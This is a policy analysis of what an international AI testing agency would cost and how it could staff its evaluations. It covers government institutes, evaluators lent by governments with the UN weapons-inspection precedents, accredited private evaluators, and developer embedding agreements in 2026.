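UK AISI is the best guide to what a government-run laboratory costs. According to its website, it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year, priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing infrastructure, and access to leading models before release. In a policy paper, the UK government promised to guarantee it dedicated compute. The computers seem to come on top of the £66 million, in which case the budget understates what the institute costs the country.

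£66 million for 100 technical staff is £660,000 each, but this overstates the cost of testing because the institute also pays for policy and operations staff, research on making AI safer, and a grant programme worth over £15 million. After the summer's testing incidents, it is due to receive an additional £120 million in October's budget, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over four years, for instance, that would raise its annual funding by almost half.

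CAISI, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is far smaller than the UK institute. Comparisons of the two differ mainly in whether they count a $10 million loan spread over two years. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* counts only the $10 million a year that Congress provides and puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of the loan, for a total of about $15 million, and finds that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

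IFP estimates that a larger but still limited CAISI, able to run basic evaluations, would need $26 million a year. One equipped for all its tasks would need $84 million, which implies roughly 185 staff based on IFP's percentages. The President's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI. In July 2026, in the week that OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach came out, Representative Jay Obernolte said the breach underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission. FedScoop reported that he had recently proposed an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million but had withdrawn it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

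The difference in funding seems to affect results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. But CAISI has also lost staff and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, so money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What a hard evaluation costs

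The cyber evaluation described earlier took 885 runs, with 59 attempts on each of five networks for each of three set-ups. UK AISI has priced similar runs on challenges from the security company Irregular, in which the model could take up to 1,000 steps. Easy challenges cost under $1 a run on average, medium and most hard ones up to $20, and a few of the hardest approached $100. All 885 runs would cost $17,700 at $20 each, or $88,500 at $100 each.

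Epoch AI's mathematics test allows more spending per run but fewer repeats. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The 68 problems therefore cost at most $20,400 per model, or $102,000 for the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, or 3%. With only one attempt at each, a model that could solve a given problem once in twenty tries would nearly always miss it. Giving every problem 59 attempts would raise the maximum cost to about $1.2 million per model.

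A spending limit can also make tests systematically understate what a model can do. UK AISI found this when it ran frontier models with much larger budgets on cyber, software, mathematical, academic and healthcare tasks. More spending helped most where the model could check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and hardly helped on a medical benchmark. An agency with a small testing budget would therefore underestimate models most on tasks like cyberattacks.

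Longer tasks cost much more to run. Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AI agents used thousands of tokens on jobs that take a human expert a minute, millions on jobs that take an hour and billions on jobs that take a week, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A 40-hour task is 40 times longer than a one-hour task but uses about a thousand times more tokens. On these round numbers, doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by between three and four.

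Evaluators can save some of this money with sequential testing, which UK AISI has proposed in place of a fixed number of runs. The evaluator keeps sampling where the result is still uncertain and stops once it is precise enough. But the rare successes that matter most for a dangerous capability are the uncertain cases, so they would still need many runs.

### A worked budget

A laboratory might employ 15 specialists in each of the three risk areas, 15 engineers for infrastructure and containment, and ten people for management and support. IFP puts the cost of one employee at $350,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, and adds 10% for other overheads and another 10% for outside contracts.

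Suppose that the laboratory tests two models a month, each before first internal use and again before release. That is fewer than the seven notable models of September 2026, so someone would have to choose which to test. If each round includes biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests, the laboratory would run 144 evaluations a year, with five or six in progress at any time if each takes two weeks. Each evaluation costs $17,700 in compute, assuming that biological and loss-of-control tests cost about as much as cyber ones. The budget for the building is based on the cost of Seibersdorf's modernisation, spread over 20 years and rounded up. The budget leaves out large computers for open-weight models and trials with human volunteers.

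| Item | Assumption | US$ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 70 people at $350,000, plus 10% | 27.0 |
| Outside contracts | 10% of the staff line | 2.7 |
| Building and security | About €80 million over 20 years, rounded up | 5.0 |
| Compute | 24 models × 2 rounds × 3 areas × $17,700 | 2.5 |
| Total | | 37.2 |

Staff make up 73% of the total and compute 7%. The laboratory would cost well under half of UK AISI's budget, which is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. The building figure is the least certain, but doubling it would add only 13% to the total. Testing all seven of September's models every month would raise compute to about $9 million and would also require more staff, so staffing would still be the largest cost.

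Now suppose that the price of an evaluation triples each year while everything else stays the same.

| Year | Compute (US$ million) | Everything else (US$ million) | Total (US$ million) | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 34.6 | 37.2 | 7% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 34.6 | 42.3 | 18% |
| 3 | 22.9 | 34.6 | 57.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 68.8 | 34.6 | 103.5 | 67% |

Tripling is a plausible assumption. If models improved enough each year that the agency had to test them on tasks twice as long, its token use would at least triple each year. Falling token prices would offset some of the added cost, and perhaps all of it. The agency could also reach the high figures much sooner by choosing longer tasks. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, a task that uses a billion tokens costs $1,000 a run. With 885 runs in each of 144 evaluations, the compute bill would be $127 million a year, more than UK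 AISI's total spending.

A treaty could address the growing cost of testing by making developers supply the compute for required tests of their own models. It would have to fix the number of runs and the budget for each run in advance. Otherwise a developer could make its model look harmless by supplying too little compute.

### What states actually pay for

The laboratory would cost $37.2 million in its first year, or about €32 million at $1.15 to the euro. That is about a fifth of the €171.4 million the IAEA plans to spend on nuclear verification in 2026. States that wanted the laboratory could easily afford it, since even its fourth year would cost only a little over half of the IAEA's verification budget.

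An agency's budget can be hard to increase. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. The secretariat had asked only for an increase to keep up with prices, but member states refused, which cut €51.0 million from the proposal over two years. Yet the document describes demand for the IAEA's services as still rising. Another €159.4 million of work planned for 2026 is not covered by the regular budget and depends on voluntary contributions. The IAEA also had cash-flow problems in 2023, which member states helped to resolve in 2024.

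If compute costs tripled each year, an AI laboratory with a budget frozen at $37.2 million could afford only about 17 of its 70 staff by the third year, after paying for compute, contracts and the building. Or it could keep the staff and the original compute budget and cut its runs to a ninth, from 885 to 98 for each evaluation. That leaves six or seven attempts per network and set-up. A model that breaks in once every twenty attempts would then have only about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once on any given network and set-up, compared with 95% under the original design. The agency could keep publishing results that became less reliable each year, even though no one had decided to lower the standard.

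States might fund a new AI agency better than they fund the IAEA. Britain's extra £120 million after a frightening summer shows that alarming events can lead a government to spend more. But voluntary money given in response to incidents tends to arrive after the tests it was needed for.

The nearest thing to a supranational laboratory is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. An international agency would probably not get powers this strong. The Commission set up the office in early 2024 and could not enforce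 these rules until August 2026, so it had about two and a half years to recruit. In 2025 it also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, on subjects including cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical and biological risks. The Commission chose to buy in part of its expertise even though it had binding powers, an established civil service and the backing of 27 states, and a new agency would probably have to do the same.

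### Hiring

The most doubtful assumption in the worked budget is that the agency can hire 60 good technical people at the cost per person IFP uses. IFP bases that figure on a salary of $195,200, the top of the US government's ordinary pay scale in Washington in 2025, and adds that senior researchers and team leads would need more if the government is to compete with industry. UK AISI's job advertisements, as reposted by Jobs Radar, give a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. At $1.33 to the pound, the upper end is about $193,000, almost the same as the US ceiling.

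An international agency would probably be in the same position. The UN system, whose pay rules the IAEA follows, bases professional salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service, which has long been the American one. UN salaries are usually free of national income tax and somewhat higher than the American equivalents, but they are still civil-service salaries, and the people the agency wants have offers from companies that also pay in shares.

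Besides pay, these recruits value early access to unreleased models and the chance to influence a government. The UK institute's head of red-teaming turned down a tech job in San Francisco to work there, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. An agency could offer the same if its mandate were strong enough that it didn't have to wait months for each model. It could also pay more if its members allowed it. Adding $200,000 to the salary of each of the 60 technical staff would cost $12 million a year, or about a third of the first year's budget. That is a lot for a finance ministry to accept for 60 people, but a laboratory whose staff can't do the work would waste more money.

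Hiring from industry also causes political trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Almost everyone with the right experience has worked for a developer, a government or an organisation that one of them funds, so any member state of an international agency could find a reason to object to a candidate.

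### Is it worth owning one?

CAISI's recent history is the best argument for an in-house laboratory. In June 2026 the US administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. By November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to AP. CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that did not enable it to publish. An agency that depended on CAISI for evidence on American models would have had nothing to show its members. With even a small laboratory, the agency could have tested those models itself, provided that it had access, and published the results under its own name. At $37 million a year, a laboratory would be inexpensive protection against one government changing its policy.

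CAISI's experience is also the best argument against an international laboratory. CAISI seems to have tested the model before the administration took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the technical findings. But the decision came out of a contest between people close to the president, and the evaluation seems to have had little influence on it. No developer or federal agency has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Unless an international laboratory had a right of access and someone had a duty to respond to its findings, it would be in the same position, while costing more and being further from the decision-makers. It would also recruit its 60 specialists from a very small pool, quite possibly from UK AISI, so the world might end up with no more testing than before.

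The second argument is about order. The agency needs a right of access to models before it needs a laboratory, because a laboratory can't test a model it can't reach. Once the agency has that right, the remaining arguments against owning a laboratory are that staff are scarce and compute costs keep growing. The shortage of staff is a reason to start small and pay well. The growing compute bill is a reason to settle in the treaty itself who pays for compute, before members can freeze the agency's budget.

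## Could governments lend the agency their evaluators?

An agency that couldn't hire enough specialists could borrow them from governments, which already employ many of the people it would want. Borrowed evaluators would arrive already trained, and the lending governments would pay most of their cost. In the worked budget, 60 technical staff would cost $21 million of the agency's $37.2 million annual budget.

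But an evaluator on loan has two employers. Someone from a British institute would report to a manager at the agency, though the British government would pay her salary and she would expect to return to it. This would matter a great deal if the agency gave her access to another country's unreleased model and her own government wanted to know how good it was. UN member states argued about such loans in the 1990s, and the weapons inspections in Iraq showed the risks.

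### Who pays and who gives instructions

The UN calls people on such loans gratis personnel, because it pays them no salary. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and forbids member states to try to influence them. In 1996 this rule did not cover gratis personnel. According to a United Nations (1997) summary of the Secretary-General's report on the practice, they mostly remained employees of their own governments and were not accountable to him. Many signed agreements with similar obligations, but in some cases the UN had no agreement with the individual. Governments chose whom to send, and the UN mostly accepted their nominees without checking their background or qualifications itself. Military officers came for at least a year, and their terms could be extended.

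These loans still cost the UN money. Governments paid about $12.5 million a year in salaries for 124 military officers. The UN spent about 20% of that amount on their offices, travel and support, or 33% including one-off costs such as furniture and computers. The UN asked lending governments to pay a 13% charge towards these costs, and some refused because they thought it was already getting a good deal.

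An AI agency outside the UN would need a version of Article 100 in its treaty, as the IAEA has in its statute. It could also put borrowed evaluators on its payroll, but that would not end the lending government's influence. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official, worked at the UN on a UN contract while on loan from his government. He applied for asylum in the United States in 1983, and the UN did not renew his contract when it expired. The International Court of Justice let that outcome stand in a 1987 opinion, which the United Nations legal record on Article 100 cites.

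### Why the General Assembly turned against free staff

The UN had 442 gratis personnel, on loan from governments, when the General Assembly's budget committee debated the practice in March 1997. Tanzania, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of 132 developing countries) and China, said that only countries able to pay for staff in New York could take part. It counted 63 gratis personnel at the war-crimes tribunals, only one of them from a Group of 77 country. Pakistan complained that 125 of the 143 military officers in the peacekeeping department were on loan, so a few states were in effect running it. Cuba alleged that some governments wanted to infiltrate the Secretariat and obtain sensitive information. United Nations (1997) records all three objections.

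Wealthier countries were uneasy too. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 51st Meeting* (1997), Japan worried that people outside the staff rules were sometimes making decisions, and South Korea objected that developed countries supplied 80% of these people. The president of the UN staff unions said people's loyalties would logically lie with whoever paid them, but did not question anyone's integrity.

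The United States, which supplied many of the officers, defended the practice because it feared that under the UN's normal appointment process the posts "never would have been filled in time". Turkey pointed out that more than a million soldiers had served in peacekeeping while on their governments' payrolls, without anyone questioning their impartiality. That argument is fair for soldiers but weaker for people whose job is to learn another country's secrets.

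The underlying cause was a shortage of money. The Philippines noted that some states behind on their compulsory UN dues still sent free staff. An AI agency with a frozen budget would also be tempted to accept free staff, possibly from the same governments that had frozen its budget.

In September 1997 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) without a vote. Apart from established categories such as interns and junior experts, the UN could now accept such staff only for very specialised expertise that it lacked, or as temporary, urgent help with a new or expanded mandate. It had to phase out the rest. The next table combines the 1996 figures with those in the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997).

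| Where they worked | October 1996 | November 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping | 141 | 130 |
| Iraq weapons inspections (UNSCOM) | 112 | Not listed |
| Humanitarian affairs | 66 | 3 |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | 55 | 52 |
| Rwanda tribunal | 32 | 7 |
| Elsewhere | 36 | 12 |
| Total | 442 | 204 |

About three-quarters of the fall comes from how the UN counted. The later list leaves out UNSCOM, and the UN moved most of the humanitarian staff into a category that the new rules did not restrict. The real reduction came later and was slow. The Secretary-General warned that withdrawing many officers at once would seriously harm peacekeeping, and planned to finish the withdrawal by the end of 1999. Under pressure from the Group of 77, he then promised to finish recruiting replacements by 28 February 1999, according to the UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities*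 (1998).

The practice has since grown again. The UN engaged 355 people in the restricted category in 2022 and 2023, almost three times as many as in the previous two years, according to the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025). The main reason was a need for expertise that the UN lacked, one of the two situations the Assembly had allowed. The newer group is less lopsided, with about 55% from developed countries. An AI agency could claim both exceptions in its first years, because its mandate would be new and specialists would be scarce. It would find it harder to justify still relying on loaned staff for its core work ten years later.

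### The inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and oversee their destruction. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid, according to a United Nations (2000) plan for the body that replaced it. Sixteen countries supplied its 112 lent staff in 1996. When the UN's budget committee approved phasing out lent staff a year later, the European Union asked that the change not endanger UNSCOM's work, according to a United Nations (1997) record of the meeting.

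In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, which then refused to let inspectors back in. On 6 January 1999 two American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy. Gellman (1999), in The Washington Post, wrote that inspectors had helped to collect intelligence that the US used to try to undermine the Iraqi regime. Lynch's *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (1999), in The Boston Globe, described American agencies working under UN cover to eavesdrop on the units that protected Saddam Hussein. Both attributed their claims to unnamed sources.

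The US government soon confirmed part of the story. A Washington Post article of 8 January, "U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM", reported nearly three years of intermittent monitoring of coded Iraqi radio traffic (reproduced in Klevnas, *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*). In a later article, Gellman gave the operation's code name, Shake the Tree. The operation used commercial scanners to pick up the radio messages Iraq sent to direct its concealment from the inspectors, and UNSCOM's leaders knew about it.

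The purpose of the eavesdropping remained in dispute. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reported that Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that it had helped with spying, and that the US denied misusing the inspections. According to an article archived by the Global Policy Forum, officials denied a joint effort to overthrow Saddam Hussein but said inspectors had tried to penetrate Iraqi security units, sometimes with American help, because those units also hid weapons. The *Washington Post* reported that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had convincing evidence against UNSCOM. His spokesman disputed that account of Annan's views the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999).

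Gellman's later article also alleged that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's remote camera system for a separate eavesdropping operation, apparently without telling UNSCOM's leaders. The US confirmation in January covered only the earlier reports, not this allegation.

The confirmed facts show how the inspections could become useful to one government without anyone acting in bad faith. The same Iraqi units protected the president and hid weapons, so one intercepted message could help both an inspector and an intelligence agency. Because UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners, putting the inspectors on the UN payroll would not by itself have prevented the operation.

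### What UNMOVIC changed

In March 1999, a panel advised the UN Security Council on future monitoring in Iraq (Amorim, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, 1999). The panel wanted inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible and monitoring to serve only the Council's resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That December, the Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

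UNMOVIC's staff were subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, worked on UN contracts and came from as many countries as possible. It could take experts on loan only in special circumstances, with its chairman's express approval. It trained people for a roster and gave them UN contracts when it called them up. Only the chairman, or someone he authorised, could speak to the press. Governments could supply intelligence but could expect none in return. UNMOVIC was funded by Iraqi oil sales, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*, so it did not depend on any one government for money.

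Britain, one of the governments most interested in Iraq, did not know for certain how many British staff worked for UNMOVIC, the UN weapons inspectorate there. In October 2002 a minister told Parliament that there were seven "as far as we are aware", and that UNMOVIC did not have to inform the government when it hired them (Hansard 2002).

The change took time and meant losing experienced staff. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and the remaining staff on government contracts had to compete for the new jobs. UNMOVIC could manage this because Iraq did not admit its inspectors until November 2002, which gave it more than two years to recruit and train. By early 2003 the inspectors were reporting that they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, although Washington and London insisted that Iraq had them. The search after the invasion found none either.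 This is a single case, but the inspectors reported findings that the most powerful member states did not want.

### Loans that work

For decades, the IAEA has used specialists lent by governments without a comparable scandal. Under its cost-free expert scheme, a government pays for a specialist who works at the IAEA in Vienna. British cost-free experts include satellite imagery analysts and specialists in nuclear accounting, according to UKNNL's *Recognised on the World Stage* (2026). UKNNL, the UK's national nuclear laboratory, manages Britain's wider support programme for IAEA safeguards, so its praise for the scheme is not impartial. Between 2021 and 2024 the wider programme delivered over £5 million of support across more than 35 tasks. Britain has also trained IAEA inspectors since 1981.

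The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee air safety, using some auditors borrowed from national authorities. It trains them and has them work through a standard set of questions in every country. Other auditors can follow the same questions and look at the same documents, so a borrowed auditor would find it hard to favor a friendly country without leaving evidence.

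The loans to the IAEA and ICAO are less risky than those to UNSCOM for two reasons. Each organisation makes its own decisions, and a lent specialist's work is only one of the things it relies on. The lent staff also usually learn less that their own governments would badly want to know. An air-safety audit of Ghana, for example, has little intelligence value to the British government.

### AI evaluators on loan

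AI evaluation is closer to the Iraqi case than to air safety. The transcripts of a cyber test show whether a model is dangerous, but they would also show a rival government how far the developer has got. An evaluator who had spent two weeks with an unreleased model would remember which prompts and tools brought out its best performance. Confidentiality rules can stop her from copying files, but her own government could still ask her informally what she remembers.

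Few countries have evaluators to lend. If the agency borrowed all 60 of its specialists from Britain, it would probably take more than half of UK AISI's technical team. If it borrowed from several countries, nearly all of them would be rich, and the Group of 77 would have the same complaint again. The UN tried to fix this with a trust fund for officers from developing countries, but by October 1996 the fund had paid for only four. A similar fund for AI evaluators would have to train people as well as pay them.

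Mixed teams are a more realistic safeguard against bias than a rule that nobody tests a model from their own country. Each team would have at least one member from a country with no major developer and a lead whom the agency employs. Six of the seven notable models of September 2026 were American and one was Chinese, so under the rule an American evaluator could test only one model, while a Chinese evaluator could test six. Washington is unlikely to accept that. If evaluators were also barred from testing rivals' models, the Americans would have none to test.

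Security clearances cause a different problem. An American evaluator may be cleared to use a classified American biology test when her Brazilian colleague is not. The colleague then can't check her work, so the agency can't fully defend the result to Brazil. The lending government may also want to approve anything the agency publishes about the test. After the US administration's ban on CAISI's publications, an agency could hardly accept that. It could agree in advance to withhold specific questions and answers, as long as it alone decided whether to publish the result.

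Many evaluators will later want jobs at developers, which pay better. An evaluator on loan to the agency could go easy on a company's model because she hopes to work there, or join the company a month after testing its model. A waiting period of six months or a year before taking such a job would help, but somebody would have to pay her during it, and some good candidates would turn down the loan.

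When Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to cooperate on testing, they said they would explore staff exchanges between their national institutes. But they are close allies with long practice in sharing secrets, so an exchange between them would be much easier to arrange than having a Chinese evaluator work alongside an American one on an unreleased model.

### What the safeguards cost in speed

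Speed is the main reason to borrow staff, but most of the safeguards cause delay. The agency should choose from several nominees and check them itself, which the UN often failed to do in the 1990s. It should give them its own contracts, have them promise to take no outside instructions, and require them to work only on its machines, where it can log what they open. Vetting and contracts could easily take months. If the agency started them only when a developer offered access, the two-week test would end before the contracts were signed.

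The agency could best avoid a delay before each test by keeping a roster of evaluators, as UNMOVIC did with its inspectors. It could vet and train perhaps 100 people in its first year, agree terms with their governments, and call up a dozen when a model arrived for testing. Keeping the roster current would take some staff time, because an evaluator who has not tested a model for a year will have fallen behind.

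Even with a roster, a government could recall its people or refuse to release them, perhaps just before a test of its leading company's model. In 1997 the UN's advisory budget committee suggested limiting the share of lent staff in any one unit. The EU opposed this, partly because units such as UNSCOM depended almost completely on lent staff. That dependence is a good reason for a limit. If no country supplied more than a fifth of the agency's 60 specialists, the agency would lose at most 12 when one government withdrew, and could still test most models.

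Evaluators on loan from governments would be most useful in the agency's first two or three years, and later for writing tests in fields such as biology, where governments hold the knowledge. Both uses fit the exceptions the General Assembly allowed in 1997. The agency's own employees should lead each test and sign the result, because member states will ask who paid the person who reached it. Each loan should have a fixed end date, and the agency should budget in advance for a permanent replacement. Otherwise it will renew the loans whenever its budget is tight.

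## Could accredited private evaluators do the testing?

Some of the best evaluators work at small, independent non-profits and companies such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, which developers have allowed to test unreleased models. An international agency could accredit organisations like these and leave its testing to them. It would then need few evaluators of its own and none on loan from governments. Private firms already check ships, medical implants and company accounts under similar arrangements, and some of them have failed badly.

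### Who does what in an accredited system

Before an outside firm could run the cyber evaluation described earlier, somebody would have to write a standard that set, for example, the minimum number of attempts and how to isolate the simulated network. An accreditor would then check whether the firm could meet the standard. Somebody would have to pay for the test, and somebody would need the power to withdraw approval from a firm that did poor work. If a model the firm had found harmless later attacked a hospital, a court might have to decide whether the firm was liable.

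Most of this chain doesn't exist for AI. Evaluation organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and refuse payment that depends on the result, according to Brundage and colleagues, but nobody enforces it. They want an accreditation programme with a basic tier and endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, overseen by a body that audits the auditors. They would model that body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI body could fine an evaluator, revoke its credentials or have someone else repeat its work with the same access. Several governments would appoint and remove its board members, so an international agency could plausibly house it.

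Liability is harder to settle. Evaluators' fees are small compared with the damage a frontier model could do, and one lawsuit could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues expect some evaluators to sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, where outside testing matters most. They propose legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, worded so that victims can still sue someone.

### A small market, mostly in two countries

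In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Even at the top of those ranges, the two together would have only 70 staff, the same number as in the worked budget for the agency's own laboratory. They may have grown since, because demand for them jumped in the autumn.

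The shortage affects the work. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI. They had six days on site in total and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment their report rated as significantly worse than a human's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

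Most private evaluators also specialise. Apollo Research looks mainly for deception, Transluce examines what happens inside models, SecureBio assesses biological risks and Irregular tests cyber skills. The agency would probably need at least three contractors to cover the main risks, and someone to combine their findings.

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most of this work. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on developers for access to their models, which it can't get elsewhere. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it this access and let it use the models for free. Irregular, a commercial company with Israeli founders, announced $80 million of investment in September 2025.

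A private evaluator can quickly lose its independence from developers. In early 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. The two would develop tests together, and a developer could have Scale run them once and share the results with institutes in several countries, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing infrastructure, which is true, though Scale sells tests and had a commercial interest in the argument. Later that year Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale. An accreditor that barred developers from owning evaluators would have had to drop Scale within months of its selection.

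Location is a bigger problem for a worldwide agency. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues suspect that other countries lack evaluators more than they lack political support for evaluation, and note that a safety framework from Shanghai AI Lab mentions third-party auditing. But they knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release. Chinese law requires a security assessment before important data leaves the country, and the United States can block Chinese access to AI data and technology. A London non-profit would therefore struggle to test an unreleased model in Hangzhou, and a Chinese evaluator would struggle to test one in San Francisco.

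If the agency accredited only the organisations that exist today, American and British testers would judge everyone's models. China would be very unlikely to accept that, and developing countries could repeat the complaint they made in 1997 about staff lent to the UN. The agency could pay to establish evaluators in, say, India, Brazil and Singapore. It could start by training academic researchers, which Brundage and colleagues suggest, but it would take years to produce a team that could bring out a frontier model's full capabilities.

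### What developers agreed to in 2026

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord did not specify who would fund the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

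Anthropic moved first, on 15 October, when it gave six employees of the evaluator METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

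Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator needs to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. But the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of commercial tie.

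METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first big report on Anthropic after the October announcement. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories announced in October, so a different agreement may have applied. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether they mattered, but readers still have to take its word for the conclusion. An international agency would find it hard to defend a finding to China on those terms, so its own staff would need to see the unredacted report.

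OpenAI's arrangement is weaker. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors and sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to, and that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI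 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The assessors still have more access than most evaluators had a year earlier. But Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and OpenAI's employees don't work under these rules.

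Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, their former colleagues will be more cautious about answering an evaluator's questions. A treaty could make it unlawful to punish employees for talking to an accredited evaluator.

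Law is moving more slowly than the pledges. An audit requirement in Illinois is due to begin in 2028, which gives developers more than a year to lobby against it. California plans a registry of AI auditors, but a registry would only show who is in business unless somebody also checked their work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions studied requires developers to have their models evaluated. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to obtain independent external evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors.

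### Ships: the *Erika*

Shipping has long had an international system of accredited testing. Under International Maritime Organization conventions, the state whose flag a ship flies must ensure that the ship is safe. Many flag states delegate safety surveys to classification societies, private organisations that write technical rules for ships and inspect them. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, but the flag state remains responsible for the surveys.

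In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker under the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Corrosion had weakened its hull. The Italian classification society RINA had confirmed the ship's certificates the month before. It had taken over the ship from a French society, Bureau Veritas, in 1998. Owners could switch inspectors as an ordinary business decision, and Malta relied on whichever one the owner picked.

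RINA argued in France that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts because it had acted for Malta. A Paris court convicted it in 2008 along with the oil company Total and others, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. The damages came to about €200 million. But when Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping in New York over the tanker *Prestige*, which the bureau had classed and which sank off Spain's coast in 2002, it finally lost in 2012.

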